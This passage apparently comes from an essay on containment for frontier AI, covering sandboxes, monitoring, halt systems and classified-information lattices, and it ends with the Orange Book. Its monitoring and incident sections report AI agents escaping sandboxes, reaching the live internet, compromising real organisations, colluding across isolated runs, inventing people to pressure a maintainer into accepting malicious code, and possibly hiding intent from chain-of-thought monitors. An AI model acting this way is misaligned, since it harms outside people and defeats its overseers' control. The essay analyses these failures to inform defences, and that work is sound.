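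The promise about strict has limits. The GPU exception, which applies only when the tester explicitly requests it, removes the separate kernel. If Hawk splits a large batch into parts, some may already be running when it rejects another. Strict also leaves out two protections by default, running programs without administrator rights and making the main file system read-only, because tasks that aren't designed for them would fail.

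Even when a sandbox starts successfully, some safety questions remain open. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but other assurance claims need further evidence. METR advises testers to launch one small run first and read back what the sandbox is allowed to access.

The advantages of "strict" come from a good default and a program that checks it, and neither requires ranking every configuration. Hawk could instead check for a separate kernel, a list of permitted sites and no provider-run search, and refuse to start if any requirement was not met. The tester could still give that set of requirements a short name. Someone comparing tests at two organisations would need the full settings, because the same name can mean gVisor at one and a Nitro Sandbox at the other.

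## Monitoring, and incidents in which one boundary failed while another held

An AI that writes training code for its developer needs permission to change that code, and a sandbox can't distinguish a useful change from sabotage. Monitoring can sometimes distinguish them because it examines what the AI does within its limits. It can also reveal that the limits have failed, and it leaves a record that investigators can search months later.

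Monitoring normally works only after an agent has begun to act, but some newer monitors come close to prevention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier still has to recognise the attempt, whereas an unplugged network cable also works against attempts that nobody foresaw.

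### Coverage

Anthropic's July policy sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. Such logs could expose an insider who already has every permission needed to do damage. The plan came due in November, when Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research.

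Monitoring only some runs can miss many problems. Before this summer's incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three runs out of many went wrong and the company reviewed a random 10% (a hypothetical figure), the chance of missing all three would be 0.9³, or about 73%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

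Monitoring also has to cover sequences of actions, because actions that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. OpenAI described a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour getting around its sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI now argues for judging whole sequences of actions, since many existing controls check each action separately.

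### Speed

Control Room, OpenAI's halt system, tracks training runs, tests and other research jobs. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the job's next request for model output fails. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system that checks permissions temporarily stores recent answers, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

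A faster halt would save little time if detection and decisions stayed slow. If the alert and the staff's check each take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows, the 35 seconds needed for the halt add about 1% to the delay. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour, and three or four more before the halt took effect.

If monitoring detects that a training job has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically, without waiting for a human decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

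If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs connected to it get no model output until it works again. An agent therefore can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room, but an ordinary fault could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or creating accounts.

### Accuracy of the record

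Many AI monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This reasoning may not match the model's real goals. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledged this problem in August and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites earlier OpenAI research in which such monitoring did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could cause a model to hide its intent.

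Mistakes in training can make monitoring less reliable. This spring, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach the model to conceal its reasoning. If that happened, a monitor would later seem to work while reading misleading text.

Records of a model's actions are more reliable than its account of its reasons, provided that the model can't edit the records. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, developers have to consider that AI systems may have manipulated the key evidence. An "eyes on everything" system that relies on AI to read the logs has the same problem.

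### Internet access by mistake and on purpose

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's later assessment explained that a misconfiguration had left an outside tester's environment connected to the real internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes this case from OpenAI's because Anthropic's models did not technically escape from their sandbox.

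Monitoring also failed. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. No other safeguard stopped the models when that configuration was wrong.

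AISI deliberately opened its connection, to measure the models' full abilities, and also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code.

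The sandbox around AISI's own systems held, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. In the worst case, the last safeguard was the maintainer, a stranger who had not agreed to take part in the test and who refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

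Internet access also weakened the separation between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Anyone who had assessed internet access only as a risk to outsiders would have missed this.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed. This search depended on having a record of the earlier tests, since a better sandbox could protect only future ones.

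### OpenAI's incidents in July and September

In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped a sealed sandbox during a test by using a previously unknown software flaw, then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The isolation between agents also failed. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. This contact probably made the attack harder to contain, because agents could learn about weaknesses from each other instead of having to find every one themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

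In September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring detected the breach quickly, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model.

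Lists of safeguards usually group detection and shutdown under "monitoring". In September, detection worked well but shutdown didn't, so a single rating for monitoring would have been too low for detection and too high for shutdown.

| Incident | Open by design | Failed | Held | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | No internet access intended | Network restriction and monitoring | Sandbox, though the models had no need to break out | Unauthorised access to systems at three organisations |
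| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No outside access intended | Sandbox and isolation between agents | Neither of these boundaries | Parts of Hugging Face compromised, with accounts affected across four services |
| AISI's test, July | Internet access | Separation between runs; monitoring was late | Sandbox around AISI's systems | Attempts to deceive real people; AISI found no resulting real-world harm |
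| OpenAI's training run, September | Use of a stored copy of the web | Network restriction and automatic shutdown | Detection | Contact with a public chatbot |

### Separate failures can have a shared cause

In three of these four incidents, at least one protection held while another failed or was absent. A developer therefore can't treat a strong sandbox as evidence that its network restrictions or shutdown system will work.

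The sandboxes held, but they may still have been weak. No agent in AISI's test tried to break out, and Anthropic's models could reach the internet without doing so. Published cases also probably exaggerate how often at least one safeguard holds, because they mostly cover failures that someone detected. If an agent escaped, disabled the alarm and erased the logs, there might never be an incident report.

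Boundaries that can fail separately don't necessarily fail independently. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one run in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures instead come from the same cause, such as a stolen administrator password that lets a thief turn off both, they fail together in about one run in 200, or 50 times as often. Testing each safeguard alone would show a 1% failure rate in either case. Two safeguards with that failure rate could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of runs.

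Stolen or leaked credentials can cause several boundaries to fail together. TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token, which works like a password, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Anyone who finds such a token may gain all the access it grants, even across several boundaries. A more capable model can also cause several boundaries to fail together if it is better at escaping sandboxes, finding gaps in networks and evading monitors.

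One safeguard can also protect several boundaries. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which should make it harder for a thief to send out weights and for an agent to reach the internet. But an administrator who changes that rule by mistake weakens both protections.

Both companies have tried to reduce these connections by removing shared services and limiting permanent access. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. A profile with one rating for each boundary has no obvious place to record such measures. Two companies could both have the highest rating at every boundary even if one lets a single administrator read the weights, change the network rules and switch off the alarms, while the other divides those powers among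 three people.

Someone therefore has to assess the whole arrangement as well as its parts. For each serious harm, the assessor can trace the possible routes to it from beginning to end and ask which account, service or mistake would remove several safeguards at once. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that was initially cut off from outside networks, apart from access to AI models, but still worked out AISI's name, an employee's full name and a timeline of some of AISI's research. Those details are fairly harmless if they stay in the sandbox, but many of AISI's tests require access to outside services, and an agent could include the details in its requests. An assessor who checked only what the agent could learn, or only which sites it could reach, might miss the danger.

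A safety case is one way to make a combined assessment, though OpenAI says it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September incident shows what can go wrong. OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The assumption about detection was correct. But detection was useful only if the run then stopped, and OpenAI doesn't mention that condition in its summary of the case.

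Attacking the whole arrangement can reveal problems that a written argument misses. In October, OpenAI reported that it had used its strongest models to test its containment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks.

A combined assessment could produce a single number, such as the yearly chance that an agent compromises someone else's systems. A regulator could rank developers by that number, which supports a single scale better than adding up separate ratings does. But the number would cover only one kind of harm, and a change that improves it, such as letting more staff read the logs, could make a leak of the company's secrets more likely.

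## Lattice models for classified information

Military secrecy relies partly on a scale of levels. US authorities mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its disclosure could harm national security, and people hold clearances with the same names. But when computer scientists began to automate these rules in the 1970s, a high enough clearance did not by itself entitle someone to read a document. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, explained that the reader also needed a specific, job-related reason to see it, called a need to know, because a secret is easier to control when fewer people know it.

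For some subjects, such as nuclear weapons, officials formalized this restriction by creating compartments. One document could belong to several compartments, and a reader needed a separate clearance for each. An officer with a Top Secret clearance but no nuclear clearance could not read a document marked "Confidential, Nuclear", even though Confidential is two ranks below Top Secret.

A label therefore has two parts, a level and a set of compartments. The set may be empty.

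### Two levels and two compartments

Suppose an office uses only the levels Confidential and Secret, and only the compartments Nuclear and Submarines. A document can belong to neither compartment, just one, or both, which makes four possible sets. Each set can be paired with either level, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 labels.

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it has all the other's compartments.

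| Label A | Label B | Does either dominate the other? | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, Nuclear | Confidential, Nuclear | A dominates B | Secret, Nuclear |
| Secret, Nuclear | Secret, Submarines | Neither | Secret, Nuclear and Submarines |
| Secret, no compartments | Confidential, Nuclear | Neither | Secret, Nuclear |

The labels "Secret, Nuclear" and "Secret, Submarines" have the same rank but are incomparable, so someone cleared for only one can't read files with the other label. A report that draws on both kinds of file must be labeled with the join of the two labels, and only people with both clearances can read it.

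Nine of the 28 pairs among the eight labels are incomparable. A chain can hold at most four of the labels, such as Confidential; Secret; Secret, Nuclear; and Secret, Nuclear and Submarines.

Each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels, but offices don't have to use them all. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reproduces a set of labels that G. W. Smith based on common military practice. It has four levels and eight compartments, so 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels are possible, but it uses only 21. Apart from the highest label, which has all eight compartments, none has more than three. The longest chain among these 21 contains eight labels, so a single scale would have to leave out most of them.

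### One file and two users

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) turned the paper rules into a mathematical condition. A program may access a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and it has all of the file's need-to-know categories. They proved that if a system starts with only permitted accesses, never changes a label and checks each new access against this condition, no program will ever have access to a file it shouldn't. They also pointed out that such a system might be useless, since the theorem holds even if the system never lets anyone read anything.

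Checking who reads each file is not enough, because information can move between files. Bell and LaPadula warned that a program might, possibly without its user's knowledge, add highly classified material to a file with a lower classification, where people without the right clearance could read it. Sandhu gives the example of a text editor that works normally but secretly copies the user's private file into a new one that the editor's author can read.

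The Bell-LaPadula model, in the form that Sandhu presents, therefore has a rule for reading and a rule for writing:

- A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

The writing rule applies to programs, not people. An official with a Secret clearance can write an unclassified letter, but must first log in at the unclassified level. This prevents any hidden instructions in the software from reaching Secret files.

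These rules protect secrecy. Kenneth Biba proposed similar rules in 1977 to protect integrity, which means preventing improper changes to information. An integrity label records how far people can trust a file or a program, and the rules are the other way round:

- A program may read a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.
- A program may write to a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.

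Suppose a file holds a missile's target coordinates and is labeled high for both secrecy and integrity. Ana is also labeled high for both, and Ben is labeled low for both.

| Rules | Ana's program | Ben's program | Flow between the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula, for secrecy | Can read and write | Can write but not read | From Ben up to Ana |
| Biba, for integrity | Can read and write | Can read but not write | From Ana down to Ben |

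The secrecy rules are meant to stop Ben from learning the coordinates. His program can't read the file, but it can write to it, because writing doesn't reveal the file's contents to him. The integrity rules are meant to stop Ben from putting wrong coordinates in the file, so his program can read it but not change it.

Secrecy rules alone would let Ben overwrite coordinates he isn't allowed to see. Sandhu notes that some systems prevent this by letting programs write only to files with the same label as their own.

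If the system applied both models to a single label, Ben's program could neither read the file nor write to it. Any program could use only files with its own label, so no information could pass between labels. The usual solution is to give every file and program separate labels for secrecy and integrity.

Sandhu shows that these two labels still fit in one lattice if the integrity order is turned upside down, so that all permitted flows run upward. With two values for each label, public information of high integrity is at the bottom and may flow anywhere. Secret information of low integrity is at the top and may not flow to any other label. The other two combinations are incomparable. For example, the missile's coordinates are secret and trustworthy, while a rumour on a public noticeboard is neither. The coordinates can't flow to the noticeboard because they would leak, and the rumour can't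 flow into the coordinates because it might corrupt them.

A higher position in this lattice therefore means that information from more places may flow there, not that protection is better. Sandhu presents Steven Lipner's design for ordinary business computing in the same form. System programs are at the bottom because they need the highest integrity, and the audit trail, a record of what programs have done, is at the top. Every program can add to the audit trail, but only system managers can read it. Lipner's design allows 192 labels and uses nine.

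### Denning's model

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, asked what any consistent set of flow rules must look like. Her model has objects that hold information, such as files, and processes that move it. It also has three parts that determine what may happen to the information:

- a set of security classes, which correspond to the labels above,
- a flow relation, written A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B, and
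- a combining operator, written A ⊕ B, which gives the class of anything made from information in A and B.

A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids. Denning showed that the classes form a lattice under four assumptions and gave a reason for each assumption.

1. The flow relation is a partial order. Information may stay in its own class. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, since a program could otherwise achieve in two steps what the rules forbid in one. If A → B and B → A, the two classes are the same, because anything in one can move to the other and there is no point in having both.
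2. The number of classes is finite, as it is in any practical system.
3. There is a lowest class, from which information may flow into every other class. Constants that appear in programs, such as the number 7, can belong to it.
4. The combined class A ⊕ B is the join of A and B. Both may flow into it, and it may flow into any class that both A and B may flow into.

The last assumption is the least obvious. It says that if A and B may each flow into C, their combination may too. Without it, a program could still copy a number from A into one file in class C, copy a number from B into another, and then multiply them. Every step is allowed, so a rule against putting the product in C would make no sense.

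These assumptions also imply that any two classes have a greatest common lower class and that a highest class exists. Denning argued that the assumptions follow from what it means for information to flow, or can be made without loss of generality.

### Computing a label for combined data

A lattice is useful because a computer can work out the label of combined data without asking an official. If a program makes a report from a "Secret, Nuclear" file and a "Confidential, Submarines" file, it takes the higher level and all the compartments, and labels the report "Secret, Nuclear and Submarines". For each file it adds after that, the program combines the file's label with the report's current label in the same way. The final label is the same whatever order the program reads the files in.

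This wouldn't always work in a partial order that isn't a lattice. Sandhu gives an example with compartments A, B, C and D, where the only labels are {A}, {B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. A document made from {A} and {B} could have either of the larger labels, but neither is below the other, so there is no basis for choosing between them. Adding the label {A, B} solves the problem. Sandhu says that adding classes can always turn a partial order into a lattice. *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, 1976) outlines a method for converting other flow policies into lattices while keeping every valid flow.

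The greatest common lower class is useful when one piece of information affects several files. Information can flow even to a file that a program doesn't change. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if *a* is 0, set *b* to 0", and *b* is not 0 at the start. Afterwards, *b* is 0 only if *a* was 0, so anyone who looks at *b* can tell whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*.

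Denning proposed that a compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, should check for such flows before the program starts. If the value of *a* determines whether a program changes any of ten files, the compiler can find the greatest common lower class of the ten and check that *a* may flow into it. If so, *a* may flow into all ten files.

### Release, intermediaries and covert channels

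If information could only flow upward, it would collect in the highest class and never come out, but governments need to release some of it. Landwehr describes two ways to do so. An author can sanitise a document by removing the sensitive parts, or officials can downgrade it if they decide its label was too high. In either case, someone has to judge whether the contents are safe to release, and the lattice doesn't help with that judgement.

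Bell and LaPadula proved that a system can lower the classification of files while running without violating their definition of security. But by that definition, a system that marked every file as unclassified would also be secure. The theorem assumes that whoever changes a label has a good reason.

The join of two labels can also be too low for the combined information. Landwehr imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Either could be unclassified by itself, and the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified, but the picture and caption together might be Top Secret. He calls this the aggregation problem. Computers make it worse because one database query can combine facts from many more files than a person could search by hand.

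Some releases have to go through a trusted intermediary. An agency might let Secret information reach the public only after a particular program has removed names and locations. Under this policy, information may flow from Secret to the program and from the program to the public, but not directly from Secret to the public. This violates Denning's first assumption, under which any flow allowed in two steps is also allowed in one. Sandhu says that designers usually treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice. Lipner's design also makes an exception by letting system control programs write to files with lower labels.

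Another gap is covert channels, which are ways of sending information through something that nobody intended for communication. For example, a Secret program that can't write to an unclassified file might take up a large amount of the computer's memory to signal a 1 and release it to signal a 0. An unclassified program can read the signal by asking for memory and seeing whether it gets any. Sandhu reports that such channels can carry up to several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit them, and that closing them can slow the computer significantly. Denning and Sandhu leave covert channels out of their models because finding them means examining how a particular machine works.

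### A separate argument for safeguards

Denning and Sandhu wrote about labels on information. Denning's reasons for expecting a lattice depend on information flowing from one place to another. Safeguards such as sandboxes and encrypted servers don't flow into one another, so those reasons don't apply to them. Requirement sets do form a lattice, but for a simpler reason.

Sets of requirements drawn from a finite list of possible protections are partially ordered by inclusion. This is because every set contains itself, two sets that contain each other are identical, and if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C.

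The union of two sets contains both of them, and any other set that contains both must also contain the union, so the union is their join. Their intersection is the largest set contained in both, so it is their meet. A lattice needs only a join and a meet for every pair. This argument holds for sets of any items, so it doesn't depend on what the protections do or whether they work.

Denning uses the same mathematical structure in an example about personal records, where each class is some combination of medical, financial and criminal information. Medical information may flow into a file classed as "medical and financial" because that class includes medical information. When sets of requirements are ordered this way, one set ranks above another only in the sense that it contains all of the other's requirements.

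Incomparability and joins therefore apply to sets of safeguards. Suppose a project that tests hacking agents needs a strong sandbox and live monitoring, while a company with a secret model needs encrypted weights and live monitoring. Neither set contains the other, and their join is all three safeguards. A regulator can find this join without deciding whether an escape is worse than a theft, much as RAND took the union of measures against insiders and criminal groups. If two laws both require live monitoring, it appears only once in the combined set.

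Military labels combine a rank with a set of compartments. The rank reflects how much harm a disclosure could do, and the compartments identify the subject. An AI rule could likewise rank the attackers that a company's model-weight security must stop, and list its other requirements separately.

Smith's 21 labels are some evidence that a system like this can stay manageable in practice. Ten AI protections would allow 1,024 sets of requirements, but a regulator might need only a couple of dozen. The comparison is imperfect because military compartments mostly follow known projects, while a regulator would have to work out which combinations of AI protections matter.

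### What does not carry over

Bell and LaPadula's rules for reading and writing have no counterpart among requirement sets. Biba's rules could still be useful inside an AI company. For example, the company could label web pages as low integrity, so that an agent that had read one could no longer change training code. But those labels would apply to information, and the rule would be one safeguard in the company's requirement set.

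A longer list of requirements is also not always safer, because adding one requirement can weaken another. For example, a containment laboratory needs lower air pressure than its surroundings, while a clean room needs higher pressure. The order on requirement sets would still rank a set with both demands above a set with only one, even if both could not be met at the same door.

Some joins exist mathematically but can't be used in practice. Sandhu discusses a policy for consultants called the Chinese Wall, under which someone who has read one bank's confidential information may not read a rival bank's. The lattice still needs a join for the two banks' labels, so Sandhu adds a highest label but never gives it to any user, which prevents anyone from combining the information. Similarly, METR's testing platform can provide either a GPU or a separate kernel for the same part of a sandbox, but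 not both. A regulator who takes the union of two requirement sets therefore has to check that someone can build the result.

Although the union meets the requirements of both existing uses, it can also be too weak for a new use that combines them, as in the Statue of Liberty example. One agent might work with company secrets but have no internet access, while another has internet access but no secrets. Neither needs a check on whether its outgoing messages contain secrets. An agent with both the secrets and internet access does need that check, but the union of the first two agents' requirements doesn't include it.

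Even if two lists are incomparable, the underlying levels of safety may still be comparable. Companies with quite different controls may stop the same thieves, as RAND's classes of attacker show.

The biggest practical difference is in how people check compliance. A computer can exactly compare two labels whenever a program opens a file, but it can't decide as easily whether a company's monitoring is good enough to count as "live monitoring".

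Even exact labels don't guarantee that a system enforces them. ADEPT, an early system for sharing a computer among many users, had labels that formed a lattice. But Denning concluded from the system's published description that a program with a Top Secret clearance could copy a Top Secret file into an existing unclassified one. The US Defense Department later had to decide which computers it could trust to enforce such labels, and it rated them on a single scale in its Orange Book.

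## The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The Orange Book's formal title is *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. A computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) published it in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as an official standard in December 1985. Buyers could use it to judge how far to trust a computer with classified information, manufacturers could see which protections to build, and officials could cite it in contracts.

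### Seven classes from D to A1

The scale has seven classes grouped into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. Each class above C1 keeps the requirements of the class below, sometimes in a stricter form, and adds others.

| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing. It is for products that evaluators examined and could not place any higher |
| C1 | Passwords, and a way for users to decide who else may open their files |
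| C2 | Permissions for individual users, a log of who did what, and a guarantee that reused storage contains no old data |
| B1 | Labels on data and users, with access rules based on the Bell-LaPadula model |
| B2 | A mathematical statement of the rules, which now cover everything in the system; a more orderly design; stronger login; attention to covert channels |
| B3 | A security core that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse fully; security alerts and recovery procedures |
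| A1 | Mathematical evidence that the design obeys the rules, stricter control of changes, and secure delivery |

The last step, from B3 to A1, adds assurance but no new features, while most of the earlier steps add both.

The Department of Defense ranked products on a single scale from lowest to highest, even though every product rated B1 or above had to enforce a lattice of labels on its data.

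### From a clearance gap to a required class

The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) gave officials a method for choosing which class to require. An official rated the least-cleared user from 0 (no clearance) to 7 and the most sensitive data from 0 to 7, then subtracted the user's rating from the data's. The result, called the risk index, determined the lowest acceptable class.

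| Risk index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual minimum class | C2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 | Beyond the technology of the time |

In an example from the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), the least-cleared users have Secret clearances, rated 3, and the most sensitive data is Top Secret without compartments, rated 5. The risk index is 5 − 3 = 2, so the system must be at least B2. If some users had only Confidential clearances, rated 2, the index would be 3 and the system would have to be B3.

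People who receive a system's output also count as users. A B1 system is enough for Secret data if every user has at least a Confidential clearance. But if the system also produces reports marked unclassified that reach people without clearances before any official has read them, the index rises from 1 to 3.

The required class also depended on protections outside the computer, which could replace some of the protection in the product. The table applied where someone might have planted malicious code in the applications. If the programmers had suitable clearances and the organisation controlled changes to the software, B2 was enough for an index of 3, and B3 for an index of 4.

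To make the subtraction possible, the Center had to account for compartments numerically. It rated Secret data at 3, but at 5 if the data belonged to two or more compartments that some users could not access. It also rated Top Secret data without compartments at 5. The Center therefore rated "Secret, Nuclear and Submarines" and plain "Top Secret" as equally sensitive, although they are incomparable in the lattice.

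The index left out how important the system's mission was, how badly people needed it to keep running and how serious the threats were. The Center used only the clearance gap because officials could apply it uniformly, which made sense for a rule that so many of them had to use. But a computer that directed air defences could have an index of 0 if all its users had full clearance, even if a wrong or missing answer could do great harm. The Center warned that such systems might need more protection than the table required.

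### Features and evidence in one rating

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains the difference between function and assurance with two painted picnic tables. They look identical and seat the same number of people, but one is made of treated wood and will last longer. A buyer can see how many people a table seats, but has to rely on evidence that the wood is treated. For computers, the evidence comes from tests, design documents and the way the manufacturer works.

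Every Orange Book class required a fixed combination of security features and evidence that they worked. A product with only C2's features would still be rated C2, even if its manufacturer had verified it as thoroughly as an A1 product. A product with all of B3's features but weak evidence for them would be rated below B3. Buyers could not tell from a low rating whether a product lacked features or evidence.

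A single feature could decide a product's rating. A 1982 draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF, which controlled access to files on mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that RACF received only C1 in 1984. The reason is not in any available record. Discussion at the time centred on the guarantee that new files would contain no deleted data, which IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. A competing product had this feature and reached C2.

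### Needs that did not fit

The Orange Book emphasized preventing disclosure, but many businesses care at least as much about integrity. A bank, for example, may worry less about a clerk seeing a balance than about a clerk changing one. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described a security model based on such commercial practices. The National Research Council noted that a product designed for their model might not qualify for an Orange Book rating, and that a rated product would get no credit for adding the model's integrity features.

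The evaluation centre replied that nobody yet had adequate formal models of integrity or availability (keeping a service running). This was a weak defence of the classes below B2, because the Orange Book required no formal model for them. Most of the rated systems in commercial use were in those classes.

Networks caused a different problem because the seven classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*. By 1991, the centre had not rated any computer with network software included in the evaluation. Using such software to connect a rated computer to a network formally voided its rating and added unexamined code that could affect security. Buyers still asked for whole networks to "be B1", and debated whether a network of B1 computers was itself B1. The National Research Council thought these debates hid the real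 difficulty, that security depended on how the parts worked together.

The scale also had no rating above A1. A government-funded project called LOCK aimed for more protection than A1 required, but it could not receive a higher rating. The National Research Council noted that a private company would have had little reason to attempt such a project, because buyers could not ask for the extra protection by class and evaluators could not confirm it.

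### Seventy-six evaluations in fifteen years

Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its release and worked for Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer that later cancelled a high-security product. His history therefore partly reflects a manufacturer's experience, though he also draws on government reports and an online forum used by both evaluators and manufacturers.

The centre expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then move on to the higher classes, where it thought the interesting work would be. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its evaluation that year because the market was too small. IBM had built a B2 system for personal computers but stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy.

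Evaluations also took more work than manufacturers had expected. The text required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more because they could not otherwise understand the products. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use. The classes looked precise but still had to be interpreted, and the forum accumulated more than 2,500 entries, including arguments over whether a channel between two programs was a "named object" that needed access controls.

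Lipner's figures show 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. One was at C1, 32 were at C2, 28 were at B1 and only 15 were at the three highest classes combined. The two busiest years, 1994 and 1995, account for 28 of the 76.

Lipner mainly blames weak demand for the shortage of high-security products. Commercial customers didn't want mandatory labels, and a message system based on Bell-LaPadula was almost unusable in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment. Separate ratings for function and assurance would not have created a market for labels. They might have helped a manufacturer whose customers wanted stronger evidence without labels, since the Orange Book offered no such rating. But the National Research Council found that many manufacturers and customers did not think high assurance was worth the cost either.

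### The case for fixed combinations

The old scale was easy to put in a contract. A buyer could ask for "C2" and trust that specialists had chosen features and tests that belonged together. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Procurement of Single and Connected Systems* (1994) supplied contract wording based on the classes.

The National Research Council saw other advantages in fixed combinations of features. Evaluators who had examined several C2 products could work faster on the next one, whereas a free choice of features might present them with a new combination each time. Manufacturers could spread the cost of a product over many customers who wanted the same rating. Fixed combinations also protected inexperienced buyers from mistakes such as choosing elaborate access controls but no log.

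Some evidence suggests that the scale pushed manufacturers toward higher classes. In 1987, a national policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major manufacturers sought C2 evaluations, and the features C2 required are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. The policy also relied on a single compulsory minimum, so a list of the C2 requirements might have worked just as well without the other classes.

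The National Research Council concluded that future criteria should be "somewhat less bundled", with published advice on which features go well together. It thought fixed ratings misled inexperienced buyers into believing that they could solve a complex security problem by choosing a suitably rated product. It cited a draft from Europe as a reasonable example of how far to separate the requirements.

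### Europe rates function and assurance separately

In June 1991, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom completed version 1.2 of their joint *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC). Under ITSEC, whoever requested an evaluation wrote a security target, which listed the product's security functions, the threats they should counter and the level of assurance the evaluators should check. The assurance levels ran from E0, for inadequate confidence, to E6.

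The person writing the target could specify functions individually or use one of ten example classes. Five of these matched the functions in the Orange Book. The others covered integrity, availability and the protection of data on networks. The Orange Book classes correspond to these pairs:

| Orange Book | ITSEC functions | ITSEC assurance |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
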